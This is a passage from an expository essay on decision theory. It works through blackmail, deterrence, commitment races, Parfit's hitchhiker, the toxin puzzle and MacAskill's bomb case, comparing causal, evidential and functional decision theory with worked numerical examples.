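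Once the demand arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. That makes their followers attractive targets. Someone with a policy of refusing receives a demand only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If that happens 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates choices by what would follow if the agent's decision function gave a different output, so it recommends refusing even after the demand has arrived. If mistakes happened more than 0.1% of the time, it would recommend paying.

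Some threateners don't bother to forecast. Let s be the share of potential threateners who make a threat regardless, and let the rest threaten only people they expect to pay, with forecasts of accuracy p. The demand is D, and they always carry out the threat, doing harm H, if the victim refuses. The average cost of meeting a potential threatener is then

- with a policy of paying: D × [s + (1 − s) × p]
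- with a policy of refusing: H × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)]

For a demand of $1,000 and a threatened harm of $10,000, this gives:

| Accuracy of forecasts | Share who threaten regardless | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $500 | $5,000 |
| 90% | 0% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 95% | 0% | $950 | $500 |
| 95% | 5% | $953 | $975 |
| 99% | 0% | $990 | $100 |
| 99% | 5% | $991 | $595 |
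| 99% | 10% | $991 | $1,090 |

Even if the forecasts are perfect, refusing is better only when s is below D/H. That is 10% in the table, but only 0.1% in the example of the $1,000,000 secret, where more than one indiscriminate blackmailer in a thousand would make paying the better policy. (If threateners sometimes back down, H should be reduced in proportion, which favours refusing.)

A policy of refusing to give in can discourage a threat only if the threat is a response to the victim's policy. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The bank would repossess the house for its own benefit, so a policy of refusing to pay would not deter the bank.

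### XOR blackmail

In the next case, the letter contains no threat. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. In both cases exactly one of "she has termites" and "she will pay" is true, a condition logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

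EDT recommends paying because, once the letter has come, paying would mean that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has them and loses $1,000,000. EDT can recommend paying even if the predictor is fallible. If 1% of houses have termites and his forecasts are 99% accurate, her expected loss after getting the letter is about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses.

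But paying doesn't affect whether a house has termites. Consider 1,000 women, ten of whom have termites, and a predictor who is never wrong. If every woman's policy is to pay, the 990 without termites receive letters and pay $990,000 in total. If every woman's policy is to refuse, the ten with termites receive letters and nobody pays. The average loss is $10,990 under the policy of paying and $10,000 under the policy of refusing, so policy-level evaluation favours refusing.

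EDT goes wrong here because it evaluates the choice only after the letter has arrived. Beforehand, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so EDT would also recommend a policy of refusing. CDT recommends refusing because the payment can't affect the house. It gives worse advice about the $1,000,000 secret because there the payment does stop the program.

### Deterrence

In deterrence, the agent makes the threat and wants others to expect her to carry it out. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits the strategist Thomas Schelling with observing that someone trying to deter an attack may be better off irrational, ill-informed or short of options. For example, a small country may prevent an invasion if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal.

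Suppose an attack would do harm A, and retaliating would do further harm R without helping anyone. Let a be the chance of an attack if others expect retaliation, and b the chance if they don't. The expected harm is

- with a policy of retaliating: a × (A + R)
- with a policy of not retaliating: b × A

If attack and retaliation would each kill ten million people, and the prospect of retaliation lowers the chance of attack from 10% to 1%, a policy of retaliating reduces expected deaths from a million to 200,000. When retaliation would do as much harm as the attack, the policy reduces expected harm as long as it cuts the chance of attack by more than half. If retaliation would do 99 times as much harm as the attack, the policy would have to cut that chance by more than 99%.

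Kavka's main example is a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that could justify it. Kavka argues that it can be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. Intentions usually matter because they lead to actions, but this one also influences the rival whether or not anyone acts on it. Kavka calls such influences "autonomous effects", and policy-level evaluation counts effects of the same kind.

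Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate if she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to. She could hand control to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If she can't do either, she might have to turn herself into a person who would retaliate, perhaps through re-education. It could then be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself. In the terms used for programs, she has to change her decision procedure to get the policy she wants.

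Kavka thought such situations would be rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) added that a country might instead leave its rival uncertain about what would happen. He accepted Kavka's reasoning about the imaginary case but thought it was irrelevant to the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised. Whether anyone should carry out such a threat after it has failed is a separate question.

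### Commitment races

Refusing blackmail and threatening retaliation both work by getting the other side to adapt. But a blackmailer can use the same strategy, because if he is known to threaten people whether or not they are likely to pay, his victims may do best to pay. Each side would like to fix its own policy and have the other respond to it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does.

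The game of Chicken shows the danger. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The row driver's payoff comes first:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other does better to swerve and lose 10 than to crash and lose 100. But if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

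Suppose each driver has one chance to commit, and they both swerve if neither takes it. Let c be the chance that the other driver commits without looking. Committing without looking is then worth 10 − 110c on average, while looking first, and swerving if the other has committed, is worth −10c. Committing without looking is better whenever c is below 10%, so two drivers who each think the other is less than 10% likely to do it will both do it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 10% of the time. They crash once in a hundred games, and each loses 1 on average. Both would break even if they couldn't remove their steering wheels.

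Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean that an agent commits before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent that keeps thinking about its opponent may discover a commitment and have to submit to it, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Adopting updateless decision theory early has a similar effect, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

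Two sides can end up in conflict even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $66.67 and Ben $33.33. If each has committed to the standard that gives them more, their demands add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

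Costly fights of this sort are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo grants this but points out that people care about their reputations and can't easily bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by altering its own code. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

### Ways to limit the damage

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends accepting unfair offers some of the time. Suppose two people are dividing $12 and a fair share is $6. If one demands $7, the other accepts with a probability just below 6/7. Demanding $7 then earns slightly less on average than the fair $6, but an honest disagreement about fairness ruins the deal only about one time in seven. The method saves fewer deals when the disagreement is larger. In the example above, Ann would accept an even split with a probability just below two-thirds.

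Commenters on the post found other weaknesses. Someone who can make a new offer after a rejection can open with an outrageous demand, which will sometimes succeed, and fall back on a fair one if it fails. Threateners also have a reason to seem as unresponsive as a boulder rolling downhill, since any sensible driver swerves for a boulder. The post's defenders reply that one should never give way to a "boulder" made to exploit people who swerve, which is good advice if one can tell such boulders from others.

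*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, raises a more basic objection. A policy of this kind deters people who know about it before they commit, but in a commitment race the other side may already have committed, having guessed that it would face a different policy. For instance, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done.

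The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) suggested that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within four days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

DiGiovanni's approach tries to make conflict less destructive without changing the parties' demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is a *surrogate goal*, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a woman would sometimes pay to stop a blackmailer from burning down her house. She makes herself exactly as willing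 to pay to stop him from burning a worthless photograph. If he finds the photograph easier to burn, he can threaten that instead and expect the same payment, and if she refuses, she loses only the photograph.

This doesn't reduce the number of threats or the amount she pays. It also works only if the blackmailer believes that she cares about the photograph. If she now has less to lose, she may bargain harder, and a blackmailer who expects this has less reason to switch to the photograph. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, an agent already in a commitment race may be too late to adopt one.

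## Following the policy when the moment comes

In Kavka's example of deterrence, a government sincerely intends to retaliate if its rival attacks. If the rival attacks anyway, retaliating will achieve nothing. Almost everyone who writes about such cases accepts that having a policy like this one can be beneficial. They disagree about whether it is rational to act on the policy once it has either produced its benefit or failed to.

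### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman with no cash is dying of thirst in a desert when a driver stops. He cares only about money and is good at reading people. He will take her to town only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. Once they arrive, he can't make her pay, and she will never see him again.

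At the cash machine, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, because she is already safe. Under both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), she should keep the money. A driver who can see that she will keep it leaves her in the desert. The case has the same structure as the $500 loan, except that she dies if the driver refuses her.

Let L be what the rescue is worth to her in dollars, D the payment, and p the driver's accuracy, which is the same for people who would pay and people who wouldn't. The two policies are worth

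- paying: p × (L − D)
- refusing: (1 − p) × L

Paying is the better policy when p is greater than L / (2L − D). If she values the rescue at $1,000,000, the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.025%.

| Driver's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |

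For paying to be the better policy, the driver's accuracy has to exceed 50% by only about half as much as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem. This is because the hitchhiker pays only if the driver rescues her, while a one-boxer gives up $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. The required accuracy rises as the rescue becomes less valuable. If the rescue is worth $2,000 to her, the driver must be right more than two-thirds of the time.

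A follower of CDT can do this arithmetic in the desert, and she would be glad to give the driver some means of punishing her if she doesn't pay. If the driver is 99% accurate, this would be worth up to $979,010 to her. Everyone agrees that she should use such a means if she has one, but they disagree about whether she should pay if she has none and is already at the cash machine.

### The toxin puzzle

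The driver rewards her based on a forecast of what she will do. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a reward for the intention alone. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Once she has been paid, she can change her mind about drinking the toxin and still keep the money.

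She would suffer a day's illness for $1 million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. She therefore expects not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink does not intend to. She also cannot plan to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight, because if that is her plan, she never intends to drink.

Kavka rules out the obvious ways around this. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. She can't take drinking as a sign that she has won, because nobody has had the offer before (or, in a variant, because past winners drank less often than past losers). She therefore has a good reason to intend to drink but no reason to actually do it. Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, any more than they can believe things at will, because intentions rest on reasons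 for acting.

Ranking policies doesn't fully solve this puzzle. If her policy is to drink, she gets $1 million and a day's illness. If her policy is not to drink and she knows it, she can't form the intention, so she gets nothing. She would do best if at midnight she wrongly believed she would drink, because she could then sincerely intend to drink, collect the money and stay well, but she can't knowingly aim at this result. The same mistake would be less likely to fool the driver in the desert, because he predicts what she will do, not what she thinks she will do.

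### Plans that stay rational

Some philosophers have replied that she does have a reason to drink. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) uses a story adapted from David Hume to explain where such a reason could come from. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's the week after. Both do better if they harvest together. After the harvests, the farmer will sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. The neighbour will help first only if he expects the farmer to help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity.

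If the farmer judges each act by what it will bring about, he will have no reason to return the help. He knows this now, so he can't sincerely promise to return it, and he harvests alone. Gauthier would have him compare whole courses of action instead. The best one he can *choose* is to give the assurance and then honour it. He would gain more by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't choose this course, since choosing it would make the assurance insincere. His reason for helping in a fortnight is that helping is part of the best course open to him.

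An objector might say that this reason is strongest today and weakens once the neighbour has helped. Gauthier answers that if the farmer foresees this change, he again can't give the assurance. That seems right, but it shows only what the farmer must believe about his future reasons to get help, not that the belief is true.

Gauthier's name for a general disposition to keep agreements with people who will probably keep theirs is *constrained maximisation*. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks an agreement whenever that pays. Which disposition does better depends on how well people can read each other. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 when only one defects. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population. Let c be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate (otherwise both defect), and e the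 chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser. The average payoffs are

- constrained: 1 + 2rc − (1 − r)e
- straightforward: 1 + 3re

Constrained maximisers do better when c/e is greater than 1 + 1/(2r), where c is how often they recognise each other, e is how often the others fool them, and r is their share of the population. The ratio c/e must exceed two if they make up half the population, and six if they make up a tenth.

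In his 1994 account, Gauthier argues that carrying out a useful plan is rational only if the agent's life then goes at least as well as it would have if they had never formed the intention. The farmer who returns the help and the hitchhiker who pays both meet this condition, because they are still better off. The government whose threat has failed would not meet it by retaliating, so Gauthier would say that it could not rationally retaliate or have formed the intention to do so.

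Edward McClennen defended a related view, *resolute choice*, in 1990. A myopic chooser does whatever looks best at each step. A sophisticated chooser looks ahead and avoids any plan she would later abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out. In the desert, the sophisticated woman knows she wouldn't pay, so she needs a device to bind herself, which may be expensive. The resolute woman avoids that expense because she can plan to pay and then do so.

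Resolute choice would also help where nobody is predicting the agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) recounts Warren Quinn's story of a man wearing an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting, permanently, for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, but the highest settings are agony. A resolute man could decide at the start to stop at setting 30, with $300,000, and then do so.

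The standard objection is that he can't, because when the week for stopping arrives he will choose again, and one more step will look as harmless as ever. The toxin puzzle has attracted similar doubts. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments that a rational intention to drink would make drinking rational, one by Gauthier and one that appeals to promises made to oneself. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) also criticises Gauthier's and McClennen's answers.

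### Making oneself act irrationally

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition because having it will benefit the agent. Parfit denies that acting on that disposition must then be rational.

In one of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that drives him briefly mad. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has good reason to leave. While mad, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that these acts are rational too. Gauthier replied that the mad acts help to convince the robber. Parfit therefore stipulates that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts achieve nothing.

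In another case, two people are on a desert island and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit applies three versions of Gauthier's view to this case. Gauthier had held two of them and might retreat to the third. The table also shows what each version would imply for the hitchhiker.

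| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Threat over the coconut | Same threat, but the disposition once saved his life | Hitchhiker in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was reasonable to acquire it | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Pay |
| acquiring it has made one's life better overall | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Pay |
| having it now makes one's life better | Hand it over | Hand it over | Keep the money |

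Only the third version avoids a death over a coconut in both cases, and it no longer supports paying the driver. Parfit makes the same point about promises in general. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement but may be only a burden when the time comes to keep it.

Parfit also rejects the argument that people should believe Gauthier's view because they would benefit from believing it. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would then benefit from this belief, but it would still be false.

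These cases count heavily against the idea that a useful disposition makes every resulting act rational. They are less decisive about the hitchhiker. The drugged man's violence is a side effect, and the robber would leave just as soon without it. The driver, however, bases his decision on whether the woman would pay, so if he predicts accurately, she can hardly be rescued without paying. Parfit would answer that the payment itself still causes nothing good, which is true, but this leads back to the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

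### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and take only one box in Newcomb's problem tend to end up better off, and they sometimes ask why their critics, if so clever, aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, which was already missing when they chose because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

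Joyce, who used the example of Rachel and Irene to defend two-boxing, also offers an explanation of why the choice feels so uncomfortable, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes at length. An act's *auspiciousness* is how good it would be to learn that one had done it, and its *efficacy* is how much good it brings about. A two-boxer may wish to learn that she took one box, since that would mean she was probably rich, and still take both because only efficacy should guide her choice. The same paper tested whether this distinction explains why ordinary people take both boxes. If it did, two-boxers should prefer to learn that they had taken one, but they didn't separate what they preferred to learn from what they preferred to do. Joyce's distinction may be sound, but it apparently isn't why most two-boxers take both boxes.

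Lewis hoped to show that one-boxers must also accept that a predictor can reward irrationality. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is taking one box, people who take one box almost always find the million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational. The same contradiction arises if the choice is taking both boxes. No such predictor is possible, so a follower of EDT can keep believing that riches are a sign of rationality. Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* likewise concludes that the argument from riches can't settle whether CDT is right.

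The hitchhiker's driver is very nearly the predictor that Lewis found impossible, because he rewards people who will pay, and EDT counts paying as irrational. No contradiction arises, because the woman already knows she has had the reward when she chooses, so she learns nothing new by paying. A follower of EDT who taunts two-boxers about their poverty is therefore open to the same taunt from people who make it out of the desert.

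Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* suggests that causal decision theorists regard rational people as those whose choices create the most wealth, rather than those who end up with the most. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave with more, but taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor has provided. This gives CDT its own connection between rationality and riches, although one-boxers have no more reason to accept this measure than two-boxers have to accept final wealth.

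In a June 2026 critique of functional decision theory (FDT), Bentham's Bulldog argues that its followers are not reliably richer. The examples are a government that might torture them and a predictor that might give $1 million to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. No theory can guard against the first example, which is like the alphabet problem in this respect. The second is less of a problem for policy-level evaluation, which ranks policies by all their results. If an agent expects to meet both this predictor and the usual one, and the usual one is right 99% of the time, two-boxing has an expected total of $1,011,000 and one-boxing $990,000, so policy-level evaluation favours two-boxing.

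The critique's more basic objection is that the argument from riches assumes what it should prove. Defenders of CDT and EDT already grant that payers do well, so repeating this gives them no reason to think paying is rational.

### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case where following the best policy looks much worse than wasting $1,000. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor who is now dead simulated the woman and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she predicted "right". The woman is the last person in the universe, and nobody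 will ever predict her choices again.

Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take the left box and burn. A policy of taking the left box kills her once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise costs nothing, while taking the right box on seeing a bomb costs $100 almost every time. The first policy is better unless she would count burning to death as worse than losing 10^26 dollars. The error rate could also be much higher. If she counted her death as a $10 million loss, the left-box policy would be better whenever the predictor erred less than about once in 100,000 times.

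MacAskill thinks FDT's advice violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the basic rule that someone who is certain what state the world is in, and what each option would give her, should take the option that gives her most. The agent can see the bomb, so she has no uncertainty for expected utility theory to handle.

Demski replied in the comments that the woman is like a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was foolish. If eight billion people with a policy of taking the left box each faced the problem every day, one of them would see a bomb about every 340 billion years. The comparison is fair as a defence of the policy, but a gambler who has lost usually has no further choice to make, whereas this woman can still save her life for $100.

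MacAskill also objected to judging choices from the prior. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy from the earlier standpoint is to order whichever one she turns out to like, which is now hummus. This answer works for the sandwiches but not for the bomb, where following the best policy means ignoring what the agent sees.

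Dai asked in the same discussion what the simulated woman saw. If the simulated woman saw no bomb, the prediction concerned a different situation, and even under updateless decision theory (UDT) the real woman should take the right box when a bomb is there. If the simulated woman saw a bomb, the woman now looking at one might be the simulation. If she cares only about herself, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she should take the right box. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai thought this might be acceptable in an AI but could be a limitation for people, who plausibly have such values.

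Perhaps the case is horrifying partly because we doubt facts that we are supposed to take as given. A real person who saw the bomb would think it far more likely that someone had misinformed her about the predictor than that the predictor had made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, and she would sensibly take the right box. But this doesn't settle what she should do if she is somehow sure of the facts.

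Guaranteed Payoffs also has awkward consequences. The hitchhiker at the cash machine knows exactly what she will get from each option, so the principle forbids her to pay. It also forbids leaving $1,000 beside a full transparent box, and repaying the colleague's $500 when nothing can compel repayment. Anyone who relies on the principle to reject FDT's advice about the bomb must accept that drivers who predict accurately will leave people who follow it in the desert.

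Gauthier's test allows an agent to pay the driver and still avoid the bomb. The payer is better off than if she had never been disposed to pay, while the woman who burns is worse off than if she had never been disposed to take the left box. But a person known to apply the test will take the right box if she sees a bomb in the left. The predictor will therefore nearly always put a bomb there, and she will nearly always lose $100. Losing $100 may be worth it to avoid having to burn.

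The test still has some unwelcome results. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone in the world is asleep, and that a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. By then, cutting off the leg achieves nothing. But anyone who values thirty years of waking life more than a leg has already gained more than she would lose, as the hitchhiker has. Bentham's Bulldog regards the amputation as plainly irrational. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg needs to explain how the two cases differ, other than in how much the person loses.

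### One question or two

MacAskill proposes assessing acts and policies separately. Chess players distinguish the standard for winning, which is checkmate, from the rules of thumb that help them win. Similarly, a person can apply CDT separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else, which MacAskill calls *global* CDT. Under global CDT, it is right to be someone who pays drivers but wrong to pay them. On this view CDT and FDT are hardly rivals, since CDT assesses acts, while most of the claims for FDT concern which kind of agent does well.

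MacAskill adds that the second question has no simple answer. If a parent knew that long-dead predictors had filled boxes for her daughter, but not what was inside, she might hope her daughter followed EDT or FDT. If she knew the contents and her daughter didn't, she would hope her daughter followed CDT. In any case, nobody could apply any of these theories all the time, and most people rely on rules of thumb.

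The division is attractive because it lets both sides keep most of what they believe. It also means that the hitchhiker, if she has the right character, will pay at the cash machine even though she regards paying as a mistake. Kavka's puzzle suggests that this may be hard to arrange. If she is convinced in the desert that she is rational and that paying would be irrational, she may be unable to expect that she will pay.

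In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski argues against the division, starting from the definition of a problem. MacAskill's bomb case describes only a *decision point*, which consists of an agent's beliefs at one moment and the actions available to it. A *decision problem*, in Demski's sense, is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world and its utility, perhaps with some randomness. The function can depend on what the procedure would do at any number of decision points, but not on the procedure's code.

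In the hitchhiker's case, for example, the woman's decision procedure is first run to find what it would do in town. The driver acts on the answer, correctly 99% of the time, and the procedure is run again if she reaches the cash machine. A procedure that pays gets $989,010 on average, and one that refuses gets $10,000. Each procedure receives one score, and the act of paying is not scored separately.

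Demski also requires the problem to be *calibrated*, meaning that the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when that agent's procedure runs. Smoking-lesion cases can fail this requirement. Suppose a follower of CDT believes, as the problem specifies, that smokers usually have the lesion. She knows that CDT would have her smoke whether or not she has it, so either the statistics are wrong about people like her or they don't apply to her. Demski thinks it unfair to fault a procedure for its choice when the problem gives it miscalibrated beliefs.

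The transparent boxes meet this standard if calibration concerns only the probability of each observation. A stricter version also requires the agent to allow that what it sees may be part of Omega's hypothetical reasoning. Under that version, agents that update on what they see can also do well, for much the same reason that CDT can recommend one-boxing to someone who may be a simulation. Demski prefers the looser version because it seems to cover more problems. On those problems, the policy that UDT would choose from the correct prior gets the highest average score.

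This makes the policy-level answer correct for decision problems as Demski defines them, but a causal decision theorist can reject the definition. She wanted advice for someone already standing at a cash machine or looking at a bomb. Demski acknowledges that David Lewis thought a decision theory should advise people who are slightly irrational or don't know themselves well, which requires no account of how they got into their situation. UDT also has a disadvantage that CDT and EDT avoid. The agent must already have the right prior, because the problem doesn't supply it to the procedure.

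Demski's other argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines a problem, is that an agent is a collection of decisions serving a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. Global CDT sets the hitchhiker's decisions against each other. In the desert, she would pay a fortune to prevent herself from following its advice in town, even though she wants to stay alive and keep her money in both places.

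This is a better objection to the division, though it is stronger in some cases than in others. The woman in town is alive because of the policy, so it is odd for her to treat her earlier self's wishes as an obstacle. The woman facing the bomb gains nothing from her policy. Demski allows that an agent may care only about what happens in the actual world and so refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the payer also gets nothing back. That part of the theory is unfinished, and it may also excuse the woman facing the bomb from burning.

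### Keeping faith with one's past self

A proposal published in July 2026 keeps FDT's recommendations but drops the claim that they are rational. It starts from the agreed point that someone who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer or pay a driver should do so. It concludes that she should make one general commitment, as soon as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while a separate subject, "commitment theory", would study what the general commitment covers.

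The hitchhiker who has made this commitment can admit at the cash machine that paying is irrational and still pay, out of something like loyalty to the person she was in the desert. In the proposal's version of the bomb case, the safe box holds a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The person who sees the real bomb weeps, curses Omega and reaches for the glitter, but finally chooses the real bomb and burns because he can't bring himself to betray his earlier self. The scene is meant to make his choice understandable, and to some extent it does, without claiming that he can change the past.

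A commitment she makes today can influence only forecasts that people make from today onwards. If the driver formed his opinion of her last year, promising herself now that she will pay doesn't improve her chances of rescue, and under CDT it only costs her $1,000 if he stops. The proposal's reply is that hardly anyone has been forecasting people's earlier selves in enough detail for this to matter. That is plausible for blackmailers and drivers, but it helps less in counterfactual mugging or Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have made the prediction before the person heard of such commitments. To cover those cases, the person would have to act as if they had made a commitment that they did not make, and CDT gives no reason to do that.

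Whether people can bind themselves by making a resolution is a question for psychology. The proposal notes that someone can tell herself in the evening to get up early and then do it, even though she doesn't feel like it in the morning. Kavka considered the same possibility. The woman with the vial could win the million by promising herself to drink, if she were one of those "strange people" who never release themselves from such a promise. Kavka stipulated that she was not one of them, and the proposal in effect advises her to become one.

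## The argument that people gain from being predictable

Deserts with mind-reading drivers are rare, so one might doubt that any of this matters in ordinary life. Nate Soares, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory (FDT), argues that it does in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way. Soares thinks that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem, for the following reasons:

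1. People give away information about how they decide. Others form an impression of them almost instantly, from their expressions, posture and tone of voice, and anyone with a routine gives away more.
2. Others act on this information. They seldom hire someone, share a flat or make a business deal before getting to know the person. At Google, Soares sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and pitched it to each of them differently according to what seemed likely to persuade that person.
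3. People can't fully control what they give away. If they could, unreliable people would simply look reliable.
4. Someone who always does what is best for her at the moment therefore tends to look like someone who does, and she misses opportunities that depend on trust.

The argument needs only a correlation between how people seem and what they do, so it can hold even though con artists often seem trustworthy and honest people who are shy often don't. But Soares specifies that the person being judged must be someone who would have given away different information if she had been going to act differently. An impression based on her accent fails this test, as does a forecast based on her height. So how many everyday decisions resemble Newcomb's problem depends on what people's impressions respond to, which Soares doesn't measure.

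Soares admits that such impressions often affect the outcome too little to matter. They can also matter without anyone noticing, because people rarely learn what others decided not to offer them. Soares knows two unreliable people who can't keep a job and blame bad luck. Each time they let someone down, they believe they are taking the best action available. But their employers may have learned that they were unreliable from missed shifts rather than from their faces.

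Being easy to read can also be a disadvantage, as it was in matching pennies. Soares gives the example of poker, where players work hard to control signals that people normally can't control.

### The job interview

Soares illustrates the argument with a job candidate who will seem either confident or shy when she walks into the interview, and will then act either boldly or timidly. If she seems confident, she gets the job, worth $100,000, whatever she does next. If she seems shy and acts boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10.

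| | She came across as confident | She came across as shy |
|---|---|---|
| Act boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Act timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Once the interview is under way, she can't change the first impression she made. Let q be the probability she assigns to having seemed confident. Acting timidly is then better by (1 − q) × $10 in expectation, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends it unless she is certain that she seemed confident.

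But a person who knows she will be timid tends to look shy, and one who knows she will be bold tends to look confident. If her manner matches her later behaviour with probability p, the two policies are worth

- being bold: p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $10
- being timid: (1 − p) × $100,000

Boldness is the better policy if p is above about 50.0025%. When p is 99%, boldness is worth $98,999.90 on average and timidity is worth $1,000. By being timid, she gives up the difference to avoid a small risk of losing $10.

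The example is simpler than a real interview, where the interviewer also sees her being bold and may like her better for it, which would give her an ordinary causal reason to speak up. She probably also thought about the interview on the way there, and deciding on the train to be bold can change how she looks when she arrives. The example conflicts with CDT only if the first impression is complete before she considers how to act, and her later behaviour affects the interviewer only by making her look ridiculous.

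### Emotions that are hard to fake

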